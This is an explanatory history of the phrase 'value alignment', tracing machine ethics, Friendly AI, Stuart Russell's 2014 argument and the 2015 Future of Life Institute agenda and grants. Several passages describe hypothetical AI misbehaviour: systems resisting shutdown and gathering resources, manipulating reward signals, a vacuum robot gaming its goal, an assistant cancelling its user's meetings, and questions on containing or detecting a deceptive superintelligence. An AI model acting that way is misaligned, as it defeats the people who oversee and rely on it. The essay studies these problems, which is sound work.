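# The term "value alignment" and the 2015 funding behind it

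## Machine ethics and Friendly AI before 2015

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system's objectives and behaviour match human values. The phrase spread in 2014 and 2015, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell began using it and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, began to fund research on the subject. By then two groups had been working on related questions for more than a decade. Philosophers and computer scientists in the field of machine ethics wanted computers and robots to take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a small research institute were working on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of ensuring that a machine far more intelligent than people would act well towards them. Some machine ethicists came to think that value alignment was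 their own problem under a new name, and that the new name attracted money and attention their field had never had.

### The origins of machine ethics

Colin Allen, a philosopher who had worked mostly on animal minds, took up machine ethics after an AI journal invited him to write an article. A leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers might help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that he was not an ethicist and so brought in a colleague who was, Gary Varner. With Jason Zinser, they published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000. Allen first asked the technical question of whether a computer could carry out an ethical theory such as Immanuel Kant's, which tests an action against principles and duties, or Jeremy Bentham's, which tests it by the happiness it produces.

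Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and his wife Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, established "machine ethics" as the name of the field, though the Wikipedia entry *Machine ethics* traces the term to Mitchell Waldrop in 1987. With Chris Armen, they presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop in 2004, and in 2005 they helped to organise the first international symposium on the subject. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), which the couple co-wrote, credits them with conceiving the whole research programme at the turn of the century.

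The Andersons used the term "machine ethics" fairly precisely. The introduction to their 2011 book, *Machine Ethics*, distinguishes ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. A robot that itself weighs whether to press a reluctant patient to take a pill would need the first kind, while a hospital's rules about when nurses may rely on a robot belong to the second. In a magazine article with the same main title as the book, Anderson and Anderson (2007) also reported building a machine that extracted an ethical principle from examples of correct ethical judgements and used it to guide its own behaviour. They claimed this only for a limited domain.

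Wendell Wallach had helped to start two computer consulting companies before he joined a Yale working group on technology and ethics. Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), had set up the group with Bonnie Kaplan, so the machine ethics and Friendly AI communities had some contact from the start. At a conference in Baden-Baden, Wallach met Allen, and the two began working on what they then called machine morality with Iva Smit, who had started the workshop there. Wallach describes this in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). Their joint articles grew into a book, Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009). The field still had no settled name, and *Moral Machines* lists machine morality, machine ethics, roboethics and artificial morality.

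Allen and Wallach started from a practical problem. Machines were already approving credit card transactions, allocating hospital resources and guarding borders, and most of them had no way to account for the harm they might do. Allen says that he and Wallach did not want to settle in advance what morality is or who has it. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that stabbing the stranger in the next seat on the train is wrong, and he thought this kind of everyday agreement was enough for engineers to start with.

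### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

In a top-down design, programmers write explicit moral principles into rules that the system must obey. Two early examples, both utilitarian, were the Andersons' program Jeremy and the Utilibot proposed by Christopher Cloos. A bottom-up design instead uses a learning algorithm, or a process modelled on evolution, to work out responses to new situations from data about how people behave or judge in cases of the same type.

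Explicit rules make a system's moral commitments easy to read, and the system can cite them to explain a decision. But it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in every situation, and a rule may require more information than any machine could collect and process. Allen and Wallach called this a "computational black hole". The clearest example is a rule to produce the best consequences, since no one has time to compute all the consequences of any action. Learning systems handle new situations better when information is limited, but once they become complex, it is often unclear why they produced a particular result.

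The philosopher Jonathan Dancy took the objection to rules further in a published exchange that followed Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*. He argued that what is right in one situation may be wrong in another that differs very slightly, and that no general principle determines how this works. Jurors who understand negligence, for example, can recognise it case by case without a general test. Dancy concluded that nobody should be trying to build machines that follow moral principles. Allen accepted much of this. He gave up the claim that the principles in ethical theories are fully general but kept them as rules of thumb, useful above all for judging an action afterwards.

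Principles play roughly that role in the hybrid design, which Allen favoured from the start. He told the Carnegie Council in a later podcast that both the 2000 paper and the book had argued for it. The bottom layer consists of trained reactions, which are fast and sensitive to context. A robot sent to fetch something should normally ask before it borrows a tool, but it should also recognise when taking the tool without asking is acceptable or even obligatory, which no short rule can capture. The top layer reviews what happened against principles. If the robot later learns that it has harmed someone, it retrains its reactions or revises the principles. Allen admitted that this was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the project became science fiction.

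### From a hammer to a full moral agent

Wallach, Allen and Smit also drew a chart that became one of the field's standard diagrams. One axis measures a machine's autonomy and the other its sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer scores zero on both, while a thermostat scores slightly above zero because it detects a change in temperature and switches the heating on or off by itself.

Operational morality comes next. The designers can foresee nearly every situation the machine will meet and program the acceptable response in advance, so the moral decisions remain largely theirs. Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can anticipate that a patient may refuse medication and program the robot's response.

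A machine needs functional morality when its designers cannot foresee every situation it will face. It works in a more open environment with more options, so it needs some capacity of its own to detect what matters morally and to choose accordingly. Few devices had this capacity. The best candidate around 2010 was probably a design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for armed military robots. It included an "ethical governor", which operated just before any action, and an "ethical adaptor", which updated the robot's constraints if a later evaluation found that it had broken a rule. Arkin treated the rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed. Allen thought this was possible only because Arkin confined the robot to a well-defined battlefield with identifiable enemies.

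Full moral agency is at the far end of the chart. An ordinary adult human has it, but no device does. Allen considered it an open question whether machines could ever reach it. He worried about the middle of the chart, because machines were gaining autonomy and hardly anyone was working on the sensitivity that should go with it.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, had a similar scheme with different labels. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent would process ethical information about many kinds of situation and find a reasonable course when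 principles conflict. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness and free will. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) recommended explicit agents as the target. In his view, pursuing full agents was "to aim too high at least for now", and implicit agents were not enough.

Moor answered the usual doubts about machine ethics. A chess program plays good chess without being conscious, because it has adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he saw no reason why ethics should be different. The objection he took most seriously was that computers lack common sense, which ethics relies on heavily. He replied that a robot distributing aid after a hurricane might still do well enough in that one job.

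### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2001, a year after Allen's paper, he published the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). It defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition sets no upper limit on how advanced the system can be. "Friendly" describes outward behaviour and implies nothing about the mechanism inside, so a Friendly AI need not copy human instincts for friendship.

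Yudkowsky started with the most capable systems because he thought AI might improve very quickly. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, would then find further improvements, and would soon far surpass people. He called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky added that an AI could acquire more hardware and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, so the climb past human level might be very quick by human standards. If so, a safeguard that works only because the system is not very bright, or because it believes something false, would fail just when it was needed. He also thought designers should not count on restraining such a system by force. They would instead have to give it goals that stay good however capable it becomes, and on these premises they would learn rather little from success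 with a simple robot.

Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to do more than obey a list of prohibitions. In one scenario that he took from sceptics, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, exterminating humanity along the way. He replied that everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly, because they have complicated machinery in their heads for judging such things. An AI that fully understood that machinery might not need the list, and an ideal one would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Three years later he revised the account in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), where he proposed aiming the system at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and warned that his own terminology was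 misleading.

Machine ethicists mostly rejected the premise that machines would advance quickly. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that his colleagues expected gradual, evolutionary development, while the Friendly AI writers presumed very advanced intelligence and asked how to make it safe. Allen was sceptical of a coming "singularity", the popular name for the moment when machines overtake people, and wanted to focus on what was likely in the next decade or so. But he also said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren did not live among robots able to do anything a person can do. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on a good deal about what machines would eventually be able to do, but they disagreed about how soon, and so about whether thermostats and care robots were a sensible place to begin.

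### Two small communities and a sceptical profession

No one seems to have counted the members of either group around 2014, and the existing descriptions come from insiders. Wallach remembers machine ethics as "a relatively small group of scholars", with two parts philosophy to one part computer science. Most held university posts, and they met at symposia and workshops. They had produced books, special issues and a few prototypes, but Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* describes the work up to then as "philosophical reflections peppered with a few experiments". Allen attributed this to the field's youth and to a clash between engineers, who like well-defined problems, and philosophers, who like controversial ones.

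Friendly AI had a narrower base, made up of one non-university institute and its readers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives some idea of the scale. Its six authors were two people from the institute, three visiting fellows and one person with no affiliation. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press, gave the same concerns a more academic standing.

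Most AI researchers belonged to neither camp. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers from this majority to study AI's long-term future, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. The 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, conferred for several months and then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. One subgroup studied popular fears about loss of control, another studied shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and the third studied ethical and legal questions.

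The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The first subgroup suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could be studied. The panel also recommended engaging ethicists. Wallach and Allen (2009) remarked in a post on their blog that July, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the list of attendees included no one from machine ethics.

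Selman later described the mood in 2009 as careful study without urgency, with warnings of risk coming from outside AI and seeming alarmist to the panel. He thought this had changed within about five years, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. His estimates of how much it had changed vary. His slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, refer to "a good fraction" of AI researchers, while Wallach's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* quotes him as saying in January 2015 that a majority now had some concern about superintelligence. Both estimates are one well-placed researcher's impression of his colleagues.

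## How Stuart Russell's phrase entered the 2015 research agenda

Selman remembered the warnings of 2009 as coming from outside AI. Five years later, one came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. In November 2014 the website Edge ran a discussion called "The Myth of AI". In a comment dated 14 November, *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) described the danger in terms that AI researchers already used.

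Russell worried about machines becoming very good at making decisions, not about them becoming conscious. In AI, a good decision is one with a high expected score on a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. A human designer normally writes this function. Russell saw two difficulties. First, the function that the designer writes may not be fully "aligned with the values of the human race", because those values are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire computing power and physical resources, because these help it succeed at its task.

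Russell described the first difficulty mathematically. If a system is optimising a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Because the variables are connected, a large change in something outside the objective can produce a small improvement in something inside it. The system makes that change because its objective gives no weight to what is changed. If people care about what is changed, they may find the result terrible. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for and not what they want.

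Russell qualified his claim with the word "often". A system gains nothing by changing a variable that doesn't affect its objective, and a weak system may never find the extreme setting that a stronger one would, so the danger grows as systems get better at their tasks. Russell added that a highly capable system connected through the internet to billions of screens and most infrastructure could affect humanity irreversibly.

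### A robot barista

An example attributed to the philosopher Shannon Vallor illustrates the mechanism. A café tells a robot barista to minimise delivery time and nothing else. The robot can carry a cup of coffee to the customer's table in 60 seconds or throw it there in 5 (all numbers here are invented). If its score is minus the delivery time in seconds, carrying scores −60 and throwing scores −5, so the robot throws the coffee.

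The robot compared the two options correctly by the only standard it has, so it has not malfunctioned. In Russell's notation, k is 1, and the designer left out variables such as scalded skin, broken cups and coffee on the floor.

Now let the designer add a cost for burns. Say that carrying the coffee burns someone in 1% of deliveries and throwing it burns someone in 90%, and that the designer counts one burn as equivalent to 1,000 seconds of delay. The score becomes:

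score = −(delivery time) − 1,000 × (probability of a burn)

Carrying now scores −60 − 10 = −70 and throwing scores −5 − 900 = −905, so the robot carries the coffee. This result depends on the size of the penalty. If the designer had counted a burn as less than about 62 seconds of delay, throwing would still have scored higher.

The new term covers only what the designer remembered. Suppose the robot can also run to the table, which takes 20 seconds and burns someone in 3% of deliveries. Running scores −20 − 30 = −50, which beats walking, so the robot runs. If it knocks over a child on the way, its score stays the same. The designer can add penalties for collisions and for frightening the customers, but the list is long even for a café. Nobody knows how to complete it for a machine that acts in the world at large.

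### Learning the missing terms from behaviour

Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way round the list. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns it. In the inverse method, the machine watches someone act and works out what reward would make those actions sensible. Russell had published on the idea in 1998, and again with Andrew Ng in 2000, well over a decade before he began to talk about aligning values.

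In the café, the robot would watch human baristas and look for the burn penalty, w, that explains what they do. They never throw the coffee, which rules out any w below about 62 seconds. They also walk when they could run. Time plus expected burn penalty comes to 60 + 0.01w seconds for walking and 20 + 0.03w for running, so walking is better only if w is more than 2,000. But they do not leave each cup to cool for five minutes, which would reduce the chance of a burn to zero. Cooling and then walking would take 360 seconds, compared with a total of 60 + 0.01w for serving at once, so w must be less than 30,000. The robot has learned from these three habits that avoiding a burn is worth between 2,000 and 30,000 seconds of delay. The designer's guess of 1,000 was too low, and with any figure in the learned range, the robot would walk with the coffee.

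This inference can easily go wrong. The baristas may walk because they are afraid of bumping into people, because they are tired, or because the manager forbids running. The robot may not be able to tell which from observation alone, and it can consider only the explanations that its designers have allowed for. The method also assumes that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, one participant rejected a more basic assumption, arguing that humans do not have utility functions at all, and added that when people's values diverge, no AI can align with all of them.

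That raises the question of whose values the machine should learn. Russell's comment refers to the human race, but a contributor to the blog Duck of Minerva, who had recently attended a conference on beneficial AI, found that people in the field usually meant "the user's values" when pressed. Political scientists and economists would call these preferences. The contributor imagined an AI assistant that notices its user is stressed and cancels all his meetings, including mandatory ones, and a much worse one that learns to serve a misanthrope. A reply beneath the post reasonably argued that most people's preferences already include the well-being of others, so an assistant that served its user at everyone else's expense would usually displease the user too, but this argument doesn't apply to the misanthrope.

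Russell later rejected the idea that he wanted to give machines a moral code. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies to a critic that nobody he knows in alignment believes there is a single universal set of human values to give machines. According to the article, he regards trying to impart "values" and "ethics" to AI as a dangerous folly. The café example shows what he means by his phrase "value alignment". The robot learns how much people mind being burned, but it does not need to mind burns itself or have a theory about why they are bad.

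### Who used the phrase first

The evidence on who first used the phrase points to Russell, though most of it is later testimony. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an undated reference entry, credits him with coining "value alignment problem" for the part of the field concerned with aligning an AI's preferences with human ones. The Duck of Minerva post also associates the name with him. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has recalled that Russell suggested the word "alignment" to the institute in 2014. Two texts from that year fit his recollection. Russell's November comment contains the word "aligned", and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI called their technical agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI also quotes the key passage of Russell's comment in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. None of this establishes when Russell first used the full phrase,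 and someone else may have used it earlier, since people commonly talk of aligning one thing with another.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and others, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Its main document was a research agenda, which Russell drafted with Daniel Dewey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published it in *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, noting that people at the conference had contributed to the draft. The agenda covers topics from unemployment and autonomous weapons to machines that rewrite their own software. Some machine ethicists later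 complained about who was missing from the meeting.

Work on the agenda seems to have begun before the Puerto Rico conference. The agenda's bibliography includes a website that the drafters consulted on 27 November 2014, less than two weeks after the date of Russell's Edge comment.

The agenda accompanied a short open letter, which *AI Magazine* printed as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015). After a few paragraphs on AI's progress and possible benefits, the signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They describe the research as interdisciplinary, involving economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. The letter contains no prediction of disaster and no mention of superintelligence, and neither "value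 alignment" nor "machine ethics" appears in it.

Russell's name is first on the list of signatures, followed by Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and by Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. The founders of the AI company DeepMind signed early, as did Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leading figures in machine learning. So did Yudkowsky, several of his MIRI colleagues, Stephen Hawking, and Elon Musk, who soon pledged money for the research. Two machine ethicists, Moor and Wallach, also signed early, but the printed list does not include Allen or either of the Andersons. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put the number at over 8,000 in a preprint of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

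The letter had to be broad enough for both Yudkowsky and LeCun to sign. The phrase "robust and beneficial" suited that purpose, since hardly anyone wants AI to be fragile or harmful. Even so, the drafters had to defend their agenda in *AI Magazine*, where they protested that people had called it "anti-AI".

### The research priorities document

The version that accompanied the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is dated 23 January. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark present it as a natural continuation of the 2009 AAAI panel and similar projects. They cite work from machine ethics and Friendly AI but do not trace its origins to either.

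The 2015 research agenda divides the research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part covers the economy, then law and ethics, then computer science. The computer science section has four headings, which the drafters explain with informal questions. For verification the question is "Did I build the system right?" and for validity it is "Did I build the right system?" Security is about keeping intruders out, and control is about whether people can still correct a system after it has started running. The long-term part applies the same four headings to much more capable machines.

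The drafters justify the long-term part by claiming only that there is a non-negligible probability that machines will surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They compare the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. They also recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, the episode behind the title of Russell's Edge comment.

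Russell's central idea from that comment appears in the document under "validity". A proof that a system works has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still behave badly, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The document's example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner that has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container. It will dump the dirt and clean it up again, for ever. Its designer should have specified a clean floor. No proof could have caught the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

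The second difficulty from Russell's comment, that capable systems will protect themselves and gather resources, appears under the heading "control". There the drafters recommend research on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to prevent people from switching them off or changing their goals. Both parts of Russell's argument are in the document, but they appear under different headings and neither is called "value alignment".

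"Machine ethics" occurs three times. It first appears in the list of legal and ethical questions, where the example is a self-driving car weighing a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive damage to property. It then appears in the short-term discussion of validity, which draws directly on the older field. The drafters take up Wallach and Allen's point about computational demands and conclude that designers may need approximations of some ethical theories that require less computation. They also suggest that ethicists and computer scientists write simplified rules together, and recommend further work on computer models of moral reasoning.

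The third mention, in the long-term discussion of validity, is the only place where the drafters compare the two problems. They write that it may not be practical to specify our preferences explicitly across broad domains "in the style of near-future machine ethics", and that this makes "aligning" the values of powerful AI systems with our own difficult. The quotation marks around "aligning" are theirs. This is the only sentence in the main text about aligning values, although in the document's last line the drafters hope that AI will remain "aligned with human interests".

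"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses the example of a utility function that encompasses an entire body of law to show why explicit specification fails. According to the paper, even a literal translation of the law is far beyond current technology, and it would work badly because lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly, case by case. Rewarding the machine for good behaviour is also a problem because a sophisticated system may learn to manipulate the reward signal. The paper therefore recommends research on systems that learn or acquire values as they run, and the first method it proposes is inverse reinforcement learning.

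The comparison is unfair to machine ethics in one respect. It treats the field as a project of writing preferences down, which describes top-down designs fairly well, but Wallach and Allen had also discussed learning and hybrid designs in the book the drafters cite. The drafters added the claim that a method good enough for a self-driving car may fail in a system that acts powerfully across many domains.

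### The longer survey and the magazine version

The Future of Life Institute also produced a much longer guide, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly to give prospective grant applicants ideas. The survey is undated, but it thanks Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for their work on the priorities document, so at least a draft of that document existed when the survey was written. It reproduces most of the shorter text and adds lists of questions from people at the institute and from MIRI's technical agenda. Many of the additions concern superintelligence, including how to contain such a system, how to detect its intention to deceive, and how quickly it might emerge.

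The survey also gives machine ethics more space. A new subsection first discusses whether an AI system should treat ethics as a constraint on its actions, as one goal among several or as its main goal. It then discusses whether designers should formulate ethics directly (top-down) or have the system learn it from human behaviour, brains and writings (bottom-up), and cites pages of *Moral Machines* on both approaches and on hybrids. According to the survey, direct formulation is enough for self-driving cars but hard to make precise enough for a superintelligence. Learned ethics is opaque, and the system may also misread the context.

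Another question in the subsection is how to write human ethical principles in a form that makes sense to a machine. The survey assigns this to "the nascent field of Computational Ethics (a.k.a. Machine Ethics)", citing Moor, although the field had held its first international symposium ten years earlier. The survey's examples of machine ethics include how to build systems that learn ethical content from people, and how to estimate the harm that errors in this learning would cause. Yet it also reprints the sentence in which machine ethics means specifying preferences explicitly. Within a few pages, the survey treats learning values from people as both part of machine ethics and the alternative to it.

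The survey uses other names for the problem. It uses Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" when discussing whether a self-improving machine will keep its original goals. Its closest match to Russell's phrase is "the value learning problem", which appears where it refers readers to MIRI's work. It also cites MIRI writers Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who object that any explicit moral code is incomplete and will produce perverse results outside the conditions its designers wrote it for.

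The version published in the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine* contained slightly less about machine ethics than the January text. Russell and colleagues kept the recommendation to study computer models of moral reasoning but cut the specific suggestions that followed, along with the citations to Bruce McLaren, who had worked on case-based moral reasoning, and to Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who had modelled morality in logic. They may have done this simply to save space.

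They also revised the account of inverse reinforcement learning. In January they had described the observed person as "a reinforcement learner", a technical assumption about how that person's mind works. In the magazine, they called the person a "rational or nearly rational actor", which is easier to understand but still assumes a lot about people. They added to the example about law that the people who apply the law presumably already have the background values that a machine may lack. They replaced the closing words about AI "aligned with human interests" with the reply to the "anti-AI" charge. The magazine also prints "aligning" without quotation marks, which looks like copy-editing because the preprint keeps them.

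The table gives the number of times each phrase occurs in the three texts, including titles and abstracts but not bibliographies.

| Text | "value alignment" | "machine ethics" | "robust and beneficial" | Machine ethicists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities document, January 2015 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Wallach and Allen, Asaro, Sullins, McLaren, Pereira and Saptawijaya, Winfield |
| Survey of research questions, undated | 0 | 4 | 2 | All of the above, plus Moor, Anderson and Anderson, and Bringsjord |
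| *AI Magazine* version, winter 2015 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Wallach and Allen, Asaro, Sullins, Winfield |

The phrase "value alignment" is much less prominent in the 2015 agenda than its later fame suggests. It does not occur in any of the three texts, although "machine ethics" occurs in all of them.

Neither Moor nor Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson appear in the January document or among the works discussed in the magazine version. The Anderson cited in the January document is Kenneth Anderson, who writes on the law of armed conflict. All three texts cite Alan Winfield's paper on building an ethical robot, but for the verification of robotic systems rather than for its ethics. The drafters describe an argument only from Wallach and Allen, and do little more than mention Peter Asaro and John Sullins, who wrote on the ethics of robots. Russell and his co-drafters had evidently heard of machine ethics,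 but they used little of it and placed most of what they used among the short-term problems.

The phrase is probably absent largely because the agenda had to cover unemployment, privacy and computer security as well as Russell's own concern, and "value alignment" would have been a poor title for all of that. Arbital similarly uses the phrase for only one part of the field and lists "robust and beneficial AI" among the names for the whole. The people who signed the letter in 2015 were endorsing "robust and beneficial" AI, and the guide for grant applicants had the same words in its title. This weakens any simple version of the claim that Russell's phrase attracted the first funding.

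### The phrase in Russell's own writing and lectures

Russell did use the phrase in his own answer to Edge's 2015 annual question, where he wrote that "research on value alignment is well worth pursuing" and again suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a method. One reason, which he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Bostrom and others, was the long-term danger that machines with the wrong values and ever greater skill at making decisions could cause problems that might even end the human species. The other, "much more immediate" reason was that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system.

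The January document also gives self-driving cars as its example under "machine ethics". In that document, Russell and his co-drafters had used "aligning" only for powerful future systems. In the Edge answer, value alignment also covered household robots, the kind of machine that Allen, Wallach and the Andersons had been writing about for years.

That spring the phrase also appeared on the Future of Life Institute's website, in a short post of 1 June by Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's co-founders. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarized a public lecture Russell had given in Cambridge, England, hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In his abstract, Russell noted that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed the recent warnings, and he said he would argue that the field needed "a fundamental reorientation". Krakovna named "containment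 and value alignment" as two of the key research problems he discussed. Her summary is too brief to show how much of the lecture concerned value alignment, but she used the term without explaining it, a month before the institute announced its first grants.

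## Who received the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

Most of the money for those first grants came from Elon Musk, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference. On 15 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced that he would give it $10 million for research. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel quotes Musk's reason, which refers to the open letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre, reported that most of the money would pay for technical research on AI and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

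*Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) confirmed the gift on the Future of Life Institute's website on 22 January. The Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists the call for proposals on the same day.

### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in a first wave of grants to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions. A project grant would give a small group roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years. A centre grant of up to $1.5 million would set up a research centre on AI policy.

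Reviewers were to judge whether each proposal was "topical" and "impactful". A topical proposal aimed to make AI more robust or more beneficial, since many others were already funding work to make it more capable. The Institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Applicants could study such systems directly or work on a near-term problem whose solution looked like a first step towards solving a long-term one. An impactful proposal promised a lot of good per dollar. Reviewers would consider its rigour, originality, likelihood of success, potential benefit and cost, as well as the team's qualifications.

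The Institute's call listed "machine ethics", already the name of a field, among its example topics and illustrated it with the research agenda's example of the self-driving car. The call did not use Russell's phrase "value alignment", so applicants did not have to adopt it. His idea would have fitted under "validity", as it had in the agenda, and the Institute referred applicants to its longer survey for more ideas.

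She would have found it under law and ethics, however, not computer science. The Institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics together, and 15% on education, but said the final split would depend on the quality of the applications.

The Future of Life Institute also tried to keep people from relabelling old work. *An International Request for Proposals* answers applicants' questions, including one from an imagined researcher who asks whether he may repackage his usual, fairly mainstream AI programme to suit the call. The Institute called this "fishing for money" and promised not to fund it, or to stop funding it if a proposal slipped through. Such a rule is hard to enforce. Two years later, a review by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had become the programme's second funder, said it was now somewhat more worried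 about projects that addressed safety in name while the researchers carried on with what they would have done anyway.

### From 300 applications to 37 awards

Applicants for project grants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words and a draft budget by 1 March. A panel then invited some of them to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a second panel met in late June to rank them. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 successful teams on 1 July, after what he called a "grueling" review of almost 300 proposals.

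The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 16 reviewers and $105 million in total requests. About one applicant in eight succeeded, but the awards totaled about 6% of the money requested. The Institute had pressed finalists to ask for less. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a write-up of Open Philanthropy's decision to contribute, reproduces an email in which the Institute told applicants that a $250,000 project had a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still.

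Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the rough minimum in the call for proposals, and only three were above $250,000. The average was about $149,000 for a project that might last three years. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to Grace's project on forecasting AI. Together with $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, it would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little for workshops and a website (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

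Several finalists told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the application was long and the likely grant was modest. Those finalists stayed in, but applicants from leading institutions withdrew some strong proposals between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why so few of the winning projects were about deep learning, the neural-network technique behind much of AI's recent progress. It never had the chance to ask the applicants who withdrew why they had done so.

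### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the foundation Good Ventures. It had made risks from AI a priority in March 2015 and considered the Institute's call the first grant opportunities explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It wanted the competition to go well, partly so that good academics who applied wouldn't be discouraged.

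Open Philanthropy's programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, who also joined the review panel. They concluded that with $6 million, the panel would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Around May they told the Institute to expect at least $1 million more, and in June Open Philanthropy sent people to the panel's final meeting. It chose to give $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the grant to August 2015, a month after the Institute announced the winners.

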